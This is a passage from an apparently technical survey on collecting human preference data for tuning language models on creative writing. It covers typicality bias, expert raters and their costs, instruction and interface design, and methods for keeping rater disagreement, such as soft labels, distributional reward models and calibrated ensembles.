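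In the previous section's ratings of human writing, experts and students agreed far more about stories than about poems, which suggests that the gap between expert and non-expert taste depends heavily on the form. The story-writing model that Li and colleagues trained offers weak evidence that the two tastes are compatible in fiction. Its reward came partly from screenwriters, and the people who preferred its stories appear, from the description, to have been ordinary annotators.

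A team could measure the gap on its own material by asking both groups the same question about a few hundred pairs. It should have some members of each group judge the pairs twice, because two groups of inconsistent raters will disagree even if their tastes are identical.

### Whether expert taste counters typicality

Professional writers are useful as raters because they notice overused language. In the 2024 study, the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the model responses, and phrases such as "a sense of" and "the weight of" were far more common in those responses than in the human paragraphs. A writer who has edited a hundred stories will cut such phrases, even though someone reading a single story may like them, and a reward model trained on those cuts will give the phrases lower scores.

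But only 17% of the edits addressed clichés. Nearly half repaired awkward wording or sentence structure, which could just as easily make text more predictable as less predictable. Even replacing a cliché often means choosing plainer wording, which can be highly probable under a base model. Comparing the base model's likelihood for each original and its edited version would show whether writers prefer less typical text. Chakrabarty and colleagues have released the data, so this would need no new ratings.

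Edits also change the wording far more often than the idea. In the 2024 study, an automatic measure classed about 70% of the replacements and insertions as keeping the meaning, though Chakrabarty and colleagues call the dividing line fuzzy. If a model writes ten sleepover stories about a pillow fort, editing each one improves the stories but doesn't make their subjects more varied.

In a later experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave several language models prompts of about 30 words and scored the results with a retrained version of their reward model. Median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. When the prompt described the content in 150 to 200 words, the newer models reached about 7.0, which suggests that the improvement came from the ideas supplied in the prompt.

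Even if experts dislike typical text, outputs can become alike if the experts share one taste. Tuning can magnify a mild preference for one style just as it magnifies typicality bias. Suppose writers choose restrained prose over ornate prose 60 times in 100 when nothing else differs. At the optimum with β = 0.1, the odds of restrained over ornate prose are about 58 times what they were in the starting model. Every story could avoid clichés and still be written in the same spare style.

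All 18 writers in the 2024 study were between 26 and 35 and had studied creative writing at graduate level. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists for American programmes, and five of them edited 57% of the paragraphs. The nine writers who tested the reward model in 2025 came from the same kind of mailing list, so their agreement with it is weak evidence of how a comic novelist or a writer from another tradition would judge the results.

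The researchers reasonably counter that writers edit in individual ways, which prevents sameness. Three writers objected to the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another had the numbers "barreling over one another", and the third deleted it. Across 50 paragraphs that all three edited, the passages they chose overlapped with a precision of 0.57, or 0.23 when a match also required naming the same fault.

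The edited texts may well be varied, but the reward model gives each one a single score, and tuning moves the language model towards whatever scores highest. If one writer's plain version scores 7 and another's wilder version scores 6.5, the difference between the writers becomes a ranking, and tuning favours the plain version.

The main results of these studies don't measure how much a tuned model's outputs differ from one another. The 2024 study counted repeated phrases in model and human text but not in the edited versions. The 2025 study measured which revision writers preferred. *Rewarding Creativity* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* report accuracy, preferences and benchmark scores. To test for variety, a team could tune one model on edited pairs and another on ordinary choices, give each the same request 50 times, and count distinct ideas and styles separately. On present evidence,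 the model tuned on edited pairs would most likely use fewer stock phrases but produce about as many ideas as the other.

### Recruiting and paying a panel

| Work | Panel | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Editing paragraphs (2024 study) | 18 writers | $100 for 25 paragraphs, about 3 hours |
| Ranking three versions (2024 study) | 12 of the same writers | $35 an hour |
| Ranking three versions (2025 study) | 9 writers | $100 for 10 rankings |
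| Editing responses for Beemo | 25 editors and 2 lead editors | $20 an hour on average |

An edited paragraph therefore cost about $4, took a writer seven minutes, and yielded a preference pair, two scores and about eight marked faults. In the 2025 study, a ranking cost $10, or $3.33 for each of its three comparisons. None of these hourly rates is high compared with the $28 to $90 an hour that raters earned for Community Alignment. Experts cost more per label mainly because their work takes longer.

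Getting enough of the writers' time is harder than paying for it. Editing the 1,057 paragraphs took only about 127 hours, but the work was spread over two and a half months because the writers had other jobs. Six of the 18 were then unavailable for the ranking study. At the same rates, 10,000 edited pairs would cost $40,000 and take 1,200 hours, which 18 writers working at the same pace would need about two years to complete. Some writers also said that editing so much similar text made them feel robotic, and the researchers warn that fatigue could make later edits less thorough.

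Experts agree too little for one person's judgment to settle a test item. For the 2024 rankings, Chakrabarty and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.505, where 1 is perfect agreement and three people ranking at random would average 0.33. If the researchers calculated W for each paragraph and then averaged, this implies a correlation of about 0.26 between two writers' rankings. The writers' general preference for edited text would by itself produce nearly all of that correlation, so there is little sign that they agreed on the cases where editing didn't help.

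As with ratings, one editor per item is enough for training pairs, but a test set needs several judges. These studies usually had three experts per item, slightly fewer than the previous section's estimate for stories and far fewer than its estimate for poems.

For variety, the total number of people matters more than the number who work on each item. The five busiest of the 18 writers each handled more than 100 of the 1,057 paragraphs, whereas an equal split would have given each writer about 59. A team could cap the number of paragraphs per writer at little extra cost, recruit from several kinds of writing, and record who made each edit. It could then train one reward model per group of writers and check whether the models give high scores to different stories.

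## Instructions, time limits and interface design

A team can also keep its existing raters and change the wording of the question, the time they have or the form they fill in. These changes are easy to make, but Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes interface design as closer to an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes affect raters. Nobody appears to have measured typicality bias under different instructions, time limits or layouts. Related studies suggest how α, the strength of the bias, might change, but most of the effects described below are guesses.

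### The wording of the instruction

Raters who are told only to pick the better response have to decide for themselves what "better" means. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examined two safety datasets and found that annotators often used this freedom arbitrarily. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever cues are in the context. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A rater with no settled view of what makes a coffee joke good could easily use familiarity as a cue.

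The best evidence that wording can help comes from research on how people choose ideas. *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations* (Calic, El Shamy and colleagues, 2020) summarises this research. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford found that people selected more original ideas when encouraged to analyse originality actively. Blair and Mumford found that people passed over original and risky ideas even when asked to choose ideas for new programmes. Telling raters that the team wants something new may therefore not be enough. Asking them to assess each response's originality before they choose seems more promising.

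A definition could make those assessments more consistent. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) asked untrained people to rate uses for objects on a five-point scale labelled from "very obvious" to "very imaginative". They left "creativity" out of the labels because people have their own ideas of what it means. Examples would make the standard clearer, but raters may reward whatever resembles the examples. If the only example of an original joke is surreal, raters may undervalue dry jokes.

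Kittel's master's thesis, *Alternative Methods to Evaluate Divergent Thinking Tasks* (2022), varied the question raters answered. In an experiment with 198 students, some rated originality and usefulness separately, and others gave one rating for "original usefulness". The single rating gave results that looked more valid, but Kittel recommends further work on agreement between raters who use it. The experiment did not measure typicality bias.

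Raters also need to understand the instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which researchers chose the same response out of four about 60% of the time, but agreed with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. To address this, a later team gave its labellers detailed instructions, feedback and an open channel for questions. These measures help raters apply the researchers' standard, so they will reduce typicality bias only if that standard credits unusual work.

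### Time limits and workload

A rater in a hurry may rely more on how easily a text reads. Paying per comparison can make raters hurry even when there is no time limit. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) paid crowd workers $0.25 per pair, based on an estimate that each comparison takes about a minute. A rater working at that pace earns $15 an hour, and one who takes 30 seconds per pair earns $30. Paying by the hour would remove this incentive.

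But reduced attention can also make ideas seem more novel. Calic and colleagues had 71 people rate 15 unusual uses for a tin can, a brick or a ping-pong ball. Each use stayed on the screen for ten seconds while tones played. The researchers randomly assigned people to ignore the tones or to count the high ones. The people who counted rated the uses as more novel but not more useful. The researchers suggest that people who think less about an idea find it more surprising.

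Distracted raters wouldn't necessarily choose more original responses. If distraction adds half a point to the novelty scores of both jokes in a pair, the preference between them stays the same; it changes only if one score rises more than the other. Counting tones also differs from working against a deadline, so it's unclear whether a time limit would raise or lower α.

Workload can also make raters disagree. The usual reference for this effect in creativity ratings is *Missing creativity*, a 2017 study by Forthmann and colleagues. By Kittel's account, it found that complex answers took more mental effort to rate, especially when raters gave one score to a whole set of ideas. Scoring sets takes fewer ratings, but the extra effort per judgment probably increases disagreement. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* also notes that workload can increase disagreement,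 and that consistency depends on the instructions, which vary between laboratories. Disagreement alone doesn't show bias, though, because tired raters may simply make random errors, which add noise. Fatigue raises α if it makes raters fall back on familiar text.

The evidence on session length is mildly reassuring. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) analysed ratings from 94 people, who each either read or listened to 20 conversations from PRISM and rated the responses. Readers averaged 79 seconds per conversation and sped up during the session, but average ratings stayed stable. However, these sessions lasted about 26 minutes, and the average could stay the same even if raters began scoring typical responses higher and unusual ones lower.

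People who rate for a living may work much longer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained strain could shift raters' preferences. They plan a test but present no data. If many raters shared such a shift, averaging their labels would not remove it, as with the halo effect. Suppose rested raters choose the more typical response 55% of the time and tired raters 65%, and tired raters supply 40% of the labels. The overall rate is then 59%, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not bring it down to 55%.

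Repetition could also have the opposite effect, since a rater who has read fifty mugging puns may be tired of them. A team could test this by estimating α separately for the first and last parts of each session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that available datasets rarely record breaks, workload or time on task, so the team would have to log these from the start. It should also log time relative to text length, which *Cascading Biases* (2022) uses as one sign that annotators are taking shortcuts.

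### Single ratings, pairs and ties

Showing raters two stories at once lets them compare the stories directly, instead of comparing each one with stories they remember. This may make a stale story look worse next to a fresh one, but it may also make a strange story look worse next to a polished one.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared two formats using 720 response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In one format, annotators rated every response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose A, B or neither and stated how large the difference was. The annotators were 33 computer science students, who received an hour of training and deliberately general instructions. Two students judged each pair, and each student worked in both formats at different times.

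Students agreed with each other about as much in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for paired judgments. But the formats often produced different labels. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each student's single ratings into a preference, the result matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "neither" as a separate answer. The pairs that caused strong disagreement also differed between formats, with an overlap of only 0.25. Some of this must be ordinary inconsistency, but how much is unknown because no student repeated the same format.

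These results don't favour either format for reducing typicality bias, but data of this kind could show whether format matters. A team could calculate each response's likelihood under a base model, then estimate α separately from the single ratings and the direct choices. The team would also need creative prompts, because unusual answers to requests for help are often bad.

The argument for letting raters declare a tie is clearer. Suppose they see no difference in one pair out of five and, when forced to choose, pick the more familiar response 60% of the time. If they have no bias on the other pairs, the familiar response wins 52% of all comparisons. A tie option would remove that advantage. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study chose "neither" about 20% of the time. Broukhim and colleagues' raters seem to have used ties sensibly. When they declared a tie, their separate scores for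 the two responses differed by an average of 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 41.7 when they picked a winner.

Letting raters mark ties leaves less training data, because ordinary DPO needs a winner in each pair and the team would have to discard the ties. Some raters may also mark ties to avoid difficult comparisons, so the team should check whether a few people account for most of them.

### Order and display

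The order in which people see responses affects their ratings, but it need not affect α. Broukhim and colleagues showed responses one after the other and found that people rated the second more favourably, although earlier work they cite found an advantage for the first. If the software randomises the order, typical and unusual responses benefit equally often, so order adds noise without favouring either kind.

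Prefix bias is the tendency to judge a response mainly by its beginning, and randomising the order of responses won't help with it. A rater with this bias would give a joke with a familiar setup little credit for an original ending. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, lists this bias among the possible problems with its data. It also suggests that a response may seem more fluent because it appears faster. Showing the finished responses together would remove the difference in speed. Raters may still skim, but a short question about each ending could discourage that.

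Showing annotators the model's most common answers beside the candidates counters familiarity more directly. Someone who has never heard the mugging pun may find it fresh, but will probably change their mind if it appears six times in a list of ten typical answers. Annotators then judge something closer to novelty than originality, with the model's own output as the reference set.

Hass and colleagues avoided the word "common" in their scale so that raters would not mark an idea down just because they saw it repeatedly. Many people suggest making art with a brick, for example, but that is still more imaginative than building a wall. Penalizing frequent ideas would be a mistake in a test of human creativity, but frequency is part of the problem for a team trying to stop a model repeating itself. If the team gives raters a list of common ideas, they may reject good responses that only superficially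 resemble one of them. The team could ask whether a response repeats a listed idea, and collect the judgment of quality separately.

### Written reasons

Asking raters for a written reason might make them notice when they chose a story only because it read smoothly. But it might also favour safe choices, because good grammar is easier to defend than a strange image that works.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when their preferences were swapped, so that the choice presented as theirs was one they had not made. A reason written after the choice may therefore have little to do with how the rater chose. The paper recommends methods that make people state their criteria before committing to an answer. For creative work, raters could note what is familiar and what is new in each response before choosing.

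Every choice should require the same amount of writing. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that annotators avoid options that create extra work, as people are known to do in surveys. A form that asked annotators for an explanation only when they picked the less typical response would push them towards typical text.

### Results from model judges

Instructions for a model judge are much easier to change. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six versions in *AIR*. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged four responses to each request, and the researchers used its judgments to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. They kept the requests and the number of training pairs the same. The table gives the trained model's average score on five benchmarks. The starting model scored 34.03.

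| Instructions to the model judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Score one response at a time | 43.45 |
| Compare a pair | 41.47 |
| Compare a pair, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Compare a pair and explain | 41.75 |
| Compare a pair, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Compare a pair, with detailed guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

Scoring one response at a time worked best, detailed guidelines worked worst, and explanations made little difference. But the benchmarks cover skills such as coding, mathematics and following instructions, so they don't measure how well each version preserved variety. The results also don't apply to people, who get tired and may skip the guidelines. A model judge could still help a team find faults in its instructions before paying human raters.

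### A randomized test of instructions

An experiment could measure the effect of instructions directly. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) provides a precedent in a simple grid-world task. Its researchers taught groups of people different ways of judging behaviour, left a control group untaught, and measured how closely each group's choices followed the intended rule. For creative writing, a team could prepare 400 pairs of jokes and short stories, matched for length, and randomly assign each rater to one of four instructions:

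1. "Which response is better?"
2. The same question with a note of similar length about something irrelevant, such as ignoring spelling mistakes.
3. The same question with a note that familiarity alone makes a response neither better nor worse.
4. "Which response is more original while still doing what the prompt asks?", with a definition and several varied examples.

All four groups would judge the same pairs in random order, with the same pay, time and tie option. A separate panel would rate the quality of each response. The team would then fit this model to the choices in each group g, leaving out ties:

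log odds of choosing A = α_g × (t_A − t_B) + q_g × (m_A − m_B)

Here t is a response's typicality, measured as in the HelpSteer test, m is the panel's quality rating, and q_g is the weight group g gives to quality. Typicality may also reflect real merits, such as clarity. Every group rates the same candidates, so the effect of these merits largely cancels when the team compares α between groups, as long as the instructions don't change how much raters value them.

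If typicality affected the first group's choices as strongly as it did in HelpSteer, and every judgment were independent, the team would need about 2,100 judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an instruction that halves the effect on the log-odds scale. Judgments by the same person are related, so 4,000 per group would be safer, with 200 people judging 20 pairs each. At 79 seconds per judgment and $12 an hour, as in Broukhim and colleagues' study, all four groups would take about 350 hours and cost $4,200, before platform fees and the quality panel.

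A lower α could still be misleading, because confusing instructions make choices more random and shrink every coefficient. If α falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while q falls from 1.2 to 0.6, raters have become less consistent but still give typicality half as much weight as quality. If α falls to 0.3 and q stays at 1.2, the weight they give typicality relative to quality has halved, from a half to a quarter.

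Raters might also guess that the team wants odd answers and choose them without liking them. To detect this, the team could add pairs in which the unusual response is incoherent. If the third group chose incoherent responses much more often than the first two groups, its lower α would partly reflect raters choosing responses because they are odd. The team could also ask raters afterwards what they thought the study was about. The team should report how many people dropped out of each group, since a demanding instruction may lead those who would have followed it least carefully to quit.

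Finally, α could fall because raters start to favour rare words while still choosing the same ideas. A mugging pun in ornate language has a low likelihood per token, but its idea is still common. The team should therefore also record how often each joke's idea appears in a large sample of the model's answers, and test whether the instruction makes raters less likely to choose common ideas as well as common wording.

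## Keeping disagreement between raters

Even a well-worded question gets different answers from different people. If six out of ten raters prefer coffee joke A to coffee joke B, most teams would record a win for A, the same label they would use if all ten had preferred it. Averages lose information too. A story that every rater scores 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half the raters score 1 and the other half score 5, even though half the raters loved the second story.

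Some teams drop items that raters disagree on. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences*. This may remove mistakes from factual questions, but for jokes and stories it probably also removes cases in which different answers would have pleased different people.

### Why raters disagree

Raters disagree for three main reasons. They make errors, such as missing a false claim or clicking the wrong button. Some items are ambiguous, so raters judge the responses against different readings of the request. Raters also differ in taste and values, and these differences would show up again if they judged the same item a month later.

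Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs from two datasets to find out why raters had disagreed. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. Ambiguous requests contributed to about a fifth of the disputes. For example, one user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt.

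Differences of taste were more common than errors. Length played a part in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%, and errors in 14% and 24%. The shares overlap because a dispute could have several causes. One dispute over aesthetic taste was about two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky".

These figures are based on the researchers' explanations of other people's choices, and a single vote doesn't show whether a rater has a lasting preference for short answers or was in a passing mood. A team could separate the sources of disagreement by asking some raters the same question again a few weeks later and by rewriting the ambiguous prompts. Errors and moods should change between sittings, and disagreement due to ambiguity should shrink after the rewrite, while differences of taste should remain after both.

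### Recording who judged and how

Perspectivism is the view that labels should record who judged an item and how each person answered. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, contrast it with the long-standing habit of treating disagreement as a problem to minimise. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) traces the statistical tradition behind that habit to Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated hidden labels together with each rater's reliability. Judge response theory similarly assumes that every response has one true originality score. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues instead that, for data with genuine uncertainty, the spread of labels is itself the correct training target.

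A perspectivist dataset keeps one row per judgment, with an anonymous code for the rater. This takes almost no extra work, and it lets researchers see which votes came from the same person, which they can't do with vote totals. If one kind of joke loses six to four in each of fifty similar pairs, the four votes may come from the same people each time, which suggests a consistent taste, or from different people, which looks more like noise.

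Rater codes also let researchers train a model that predicts each person's judgments. But Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, found that these models generally do better on raters who tend to agree with others. Raters who had supplied more labels were not significantly easier to predict. Careless raters also disagree with others, which could explain part of the pattern. Even so, the models may be least accurate for people with unusual taste, whose judgments matter most for variety.

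### Twenty-five judgments per item

Most preference datasets have too few raters per item to show how opinion divides. Jiang and colleagues, who measured repetition across models in *Artificial Hivemind*, also collected human judgments with many more raters per item. For each of 50 open-ended requests, they grouped many models' responses into 15 clusters of similar text and picked one response from each cluster, for a total of 750. Twenty-five people rated each response from 1 to 5, and 25 people judged each of 500 pairs on a five-step scale with "similar" in the middle.

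The 2,296 raters made 31,250 judgments and often disagreed about which response was better. They judged only overall quality, so the data can't show how much people disagree about originality. All the raters spoke English as their first language, and about 85% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so worldwide opinion may be more divided.

Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with the likelihood that language models gave each response, the scores of six reward models, and the ratings of model judges. The table shows the average correlations for all responses and for the most disputed ones. Entropy measures how evenly the ratings spread over the five scores.

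| Responses | Likelihood | Reward models | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 120 most disputed, by entropy | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 30 most disputed, by entropy | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| 30 most disputed, by share of raters outside the majority | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The correlations also fell when responses were similar in quality. When the researchers removed responses with unusually high or low ratings, leaving 598, the average correlation for reward models dropped from 0.33 to 0.21. Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores match human ratings less well when several responses are about equally good or when raters disagree.

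Part of this drop would occur even if the automatic scores were equally accurate for all responses, because correlations shrink when one of the two quantities hardly varies. If 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average must be 3, so the most disputed responses have similar averages. The drop also depends on the choice of measure. On the 30 most disputed responses, reward models did worse than usual by one measure and slightly better by another, and a correlation from 30 items has a standard error of nearly 0.2. The drop is clearer for likelihood than for reward models or judges.

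### What extra raters cost

If opinion is evenly divided, the share of n raters who choose A has a standard error of √(0.25/n). The table applies this formula to a budget of 12,500 judgments, the number Jiang and colleagues collected for pairs.

| Raters per pair | Pairs covered | Standard error of an even split | Chance that an even split looks unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,500 | 0.50 | 100% |
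| 3 | 4,167 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,250 | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| 25 | 500 | 0.10 | Almost none |

When people are evenly divided over a pair of responses, three raters will still all agree about a quarter of the time. With ten raters, the minimum for the overlapping part of the Community Alignment dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released, this almost never happens. But adding raters to each pair means covering fewer pairs on the same budget. At one minute per judgment and the $15 an hour that Jiang and colleagues paid, 12,500 judgments cost about $3,100. That is enough for 12,500 pairs with one rater each, or 500 pairs with 25 raters each.

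Hiring many raters per pair is usually too expensive for training data. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) score reward models by the squared difference between the split they predict and the split among raters. They prove that having few raters per pair adds the same amount, on average, to every model's error, so the best model should still have the lowest measured error, given enough pairs. For an even split, the added error is 0.083 with three raters and 0.01 with 25.

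If a team chooses raters at random, it can learn from one judgment per pair, because the reward model can estimate how raters would split from many similar pairs. But with only one judgment, the team can't check the estimate for a particular pair or tell disagreement from error. So, as with originality ratings, a small test set needs more judgments per pair, ideally 25.

### Training on the split

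The simplest way to use a split vote is to train on it directly. If 60% of raters preferred A, the soft label is 0.6, and the reward model's loss for the pair is

loss = −0.6 × log σ(d) − 0.4 × log σ(−d)

Here d is A's score minus B's, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is lowest when d is 0.41, which gives A a 60% chance of winning. A majority label records only A's win, so the loss keeps falling as d grows, and training pushes the two scores apart as if everyone had preferred A. Soft labels keep the gap in line with how raters split, though tuning can still turn a small gap into a policy that strongly favors A.

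A team can get the same average loss by entering the pair ten times, with A as the winner in six copies and B in four. *Same Target, Different Basins* compares ways of encoding the same split as hard or soft labels and describes how the trained solutions differ.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, using either the majority label or all four raters' votes. On pairs where raters agreed, the majority-trained model gave the preferred response an average 79% chance of winning, and the model trained on every vote gave it 67%. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Training on every vote made the model less confident in general, but it still treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones. A likely reason is that it is hard to learn from a few thousand examples which pairs will divide people.

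Soft labels require several raters per pair. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a cheaper substitute by having Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times. The more its judgments agreed, the larger the margin they required between the reward model's scores for the two responses. The required margin was 1 for a 10–0 vote, 0.8 for 9–1 and 0 for 5–5. This raised the reward model's correlation with human estimates from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers, but made no real difference on prompts with one correct answer.

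The test had only 150 pairs and three annotators, who estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. Asking for such estimates is a cheap way to learn about disagreement, although people may misjudge what others like. The ten machine votes are harder to rely on for creative work, because asking one model ten times measures that model's uncertainty. A model that almost always compares time to a river may not reproduce the range of human taste.

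### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts how much opinions of a response will vary as well as how good it is on average. In the Gaussian version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If raters' opinions of the two responses vary independently, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0.25 between the means and a combined standard deviation of 1 give A a 60% chance. So do a difference of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 10. One pair's votes therefore can't distinguish two similar jokes from two very different jokes that polarise people. Separate ratings of each response help, because they show the spread directly.

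Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that their distributional models were better than standard reward models at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. Their models' AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed pair, was 0.16 higher. This ability is useful for deciding which pairs need more raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the Gaussian approach further, using soft labels from four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

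A team that knows the spread of ratings still has to decide whether to reward it. Suppose a familiar story has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a strange one has a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The familiar story wins on the mean alone. If the team adds half the standard deviation to each mean, the strange story wins by 3.9 to 3.75. If it subtracts half instead, to avoid upsetting anyone, the familiar story wins by 3.25 to 2.7. Adding the spread favours responses that some people love, but it equally favours responses that half the raters find offensive, so the team would need a separate limit on harm.

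### Rewards for separate groups

Another option is to train a separate reward model or language model for each group of raters. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) takes a similar approach, combining a main language model with smaller models that represent different communities.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested group-specific tuning on real ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts on five scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did.

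The researchers then used DPO to tune seven language models on different versions of the data. Models tuned on ratings from liberal, white and female participants improved by 3 to 5 percentage points more than those tuned on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants. So the choice of raters affects what the model writes. But people in the same demographic group also often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For fiction, a team might do better to group raters by what they read, or by how they voted on earlier pairs.

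In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement: keeping every rating, taking the majority vote, keeping only unanimous items, using the first rater's score, and averaging. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since the 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 responses and majority voting combines the ratings for each response into one.

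This is evidence that individual ratings make better training data, but it is little evidence about variety, because Ali and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 0, where a model gives essentially the same answer every time. They measured how toxic and emotionally aware the answers were. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) pursues a different goal, which is to train a model to vary its answers as people's values vary. It uses survey-style data that give the spread of human values for every question, and notes that few other papers have tried this.

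### Ensembles that match the split

Halpern and colleagues propose a way to preserve disagreement without knowing who the raters are or sorting them into groups. They train several reward models, give each a weight, and let them vote on every pair. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if its votes divide as people's do. With weights α_j that add up to one, the share of the ensemble that prefers A is

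p̂(A, B) = sum of α_j over the reward models that score A above B

and the calibration error, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses, is

error = average of (p̂(A, B) − p*(A, B))²

where p* is the true share of people who prefer A. Suppose that share is 60%, and three reward models have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the one with weight 0.5 prefers A, then p̂ is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.01. A single reward model that puts A first has p̂ = 1 and an error of 0.16.

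Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, but a small ensemble can come close. If we pick k people at random and copy their preferences perfectly into k reward models, the expected squared error is p*(1 − p*)/k, as it is for a panel of raters. This is at most 1/(4k), or about 0.03 for eight models.

Nobody can copy people's preferences perfectly, so Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble in stages. They train the first reward model on the vote shares. They train each later model on the difference between the actual vote split and the ensemble's current prediction, then readjust all the weights. They used this method to build ensembles of eight models, starting from Llama-3-8B, on four datasets, one of which used model-generated scores instead of human votes.

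On held-out prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single ranking on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six. That comparison counts only which response each reward model scores higher. If the measure used probabilities instead, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that gave response A a 60% chance would have no error when 60% of raters preferred A. Halpern and colleagues use rankings because a tuned model's behaviour depends largely on which responses score higher.

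To produce text, a developer would tune one language model on each reward model, then pick one of these language models at random for each request, in proportion to the reward models' weights. If each of the three reward models above scores a different joke highest and each tuned model produces only that joke, two requests produce different jokes 62% of the time, the same rate as the base model in the earlier example. The developer would have to train and run several language models, and Halpern and colleagues did not tune any. They used the reward models to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed.

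### Different tastes can share a favourite

Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose everyone likes the mugging pun best, but half the raters prefer joke B to joke C and the other half prefer C to B. Two equally weighted reward models, one for each half, match the vote split on every pair exactly. The dataset has preserved all the disagreement, but the raters disagreed only about which joke came second, so both reward models rank the mugging pun first and the language models tuned on them both learn to tell it.

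Pairwise votes also leave people's favourites uncertain. Suppose every pair among jokes A, B and C splits evenly. Half the raters may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favourite. Or half may rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, so B is the favourite of half the raters. An ensemble built on either pair of rankings would be perfectly calibrated, but only the second would ever produce joke B. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that people must rank several responses or choose the best one to reveal their favourites.

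Some evidence suggests that people with different tastes converge on conventional answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed people with widely varying values, yet many picked the same default answer. In Jiang and colleagues' data, responses to which language models assigned higher probability tended to have higher average ratings, though this must partly reflect quality.

Before training anything, a team can check for a shared favourite by showing 25 people the same eight jokes and asking each to choose one. If 20 choose the mugging pun, preserving their disagreement will add little variety. If the choices spread over five or six jokes, preserving it could add much more. For the mugging pun, the team would need to ask about originality or novelty directly, since even people who are tired of it may still think it is the best of the eight.

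### Minority votes that are wrong or harmful

The main objection to keeping every vote is that some minority judgments deserve to lose. A rater who overlooked a false claim has not expressed a different taste. Random clicking causes a similar problem. If a share e of raters click at random and a share p of the others prefer A, the observed share is

observed share = (1 − e) × p + e/2

If 10% of clicks are random, a pair on which every careful rater prefers A will show about a 95–5 split. An ensemble that matches this split would give 5% of its weight to a preference that nobody holds. If repeated questions or attention checks provide an estimate of the random-click rate e, the team can recover the share of careful raters who prefer A: (0.95 − 0.05)/0.9 = 1. Factual mistakes that many raters share need a separate check.

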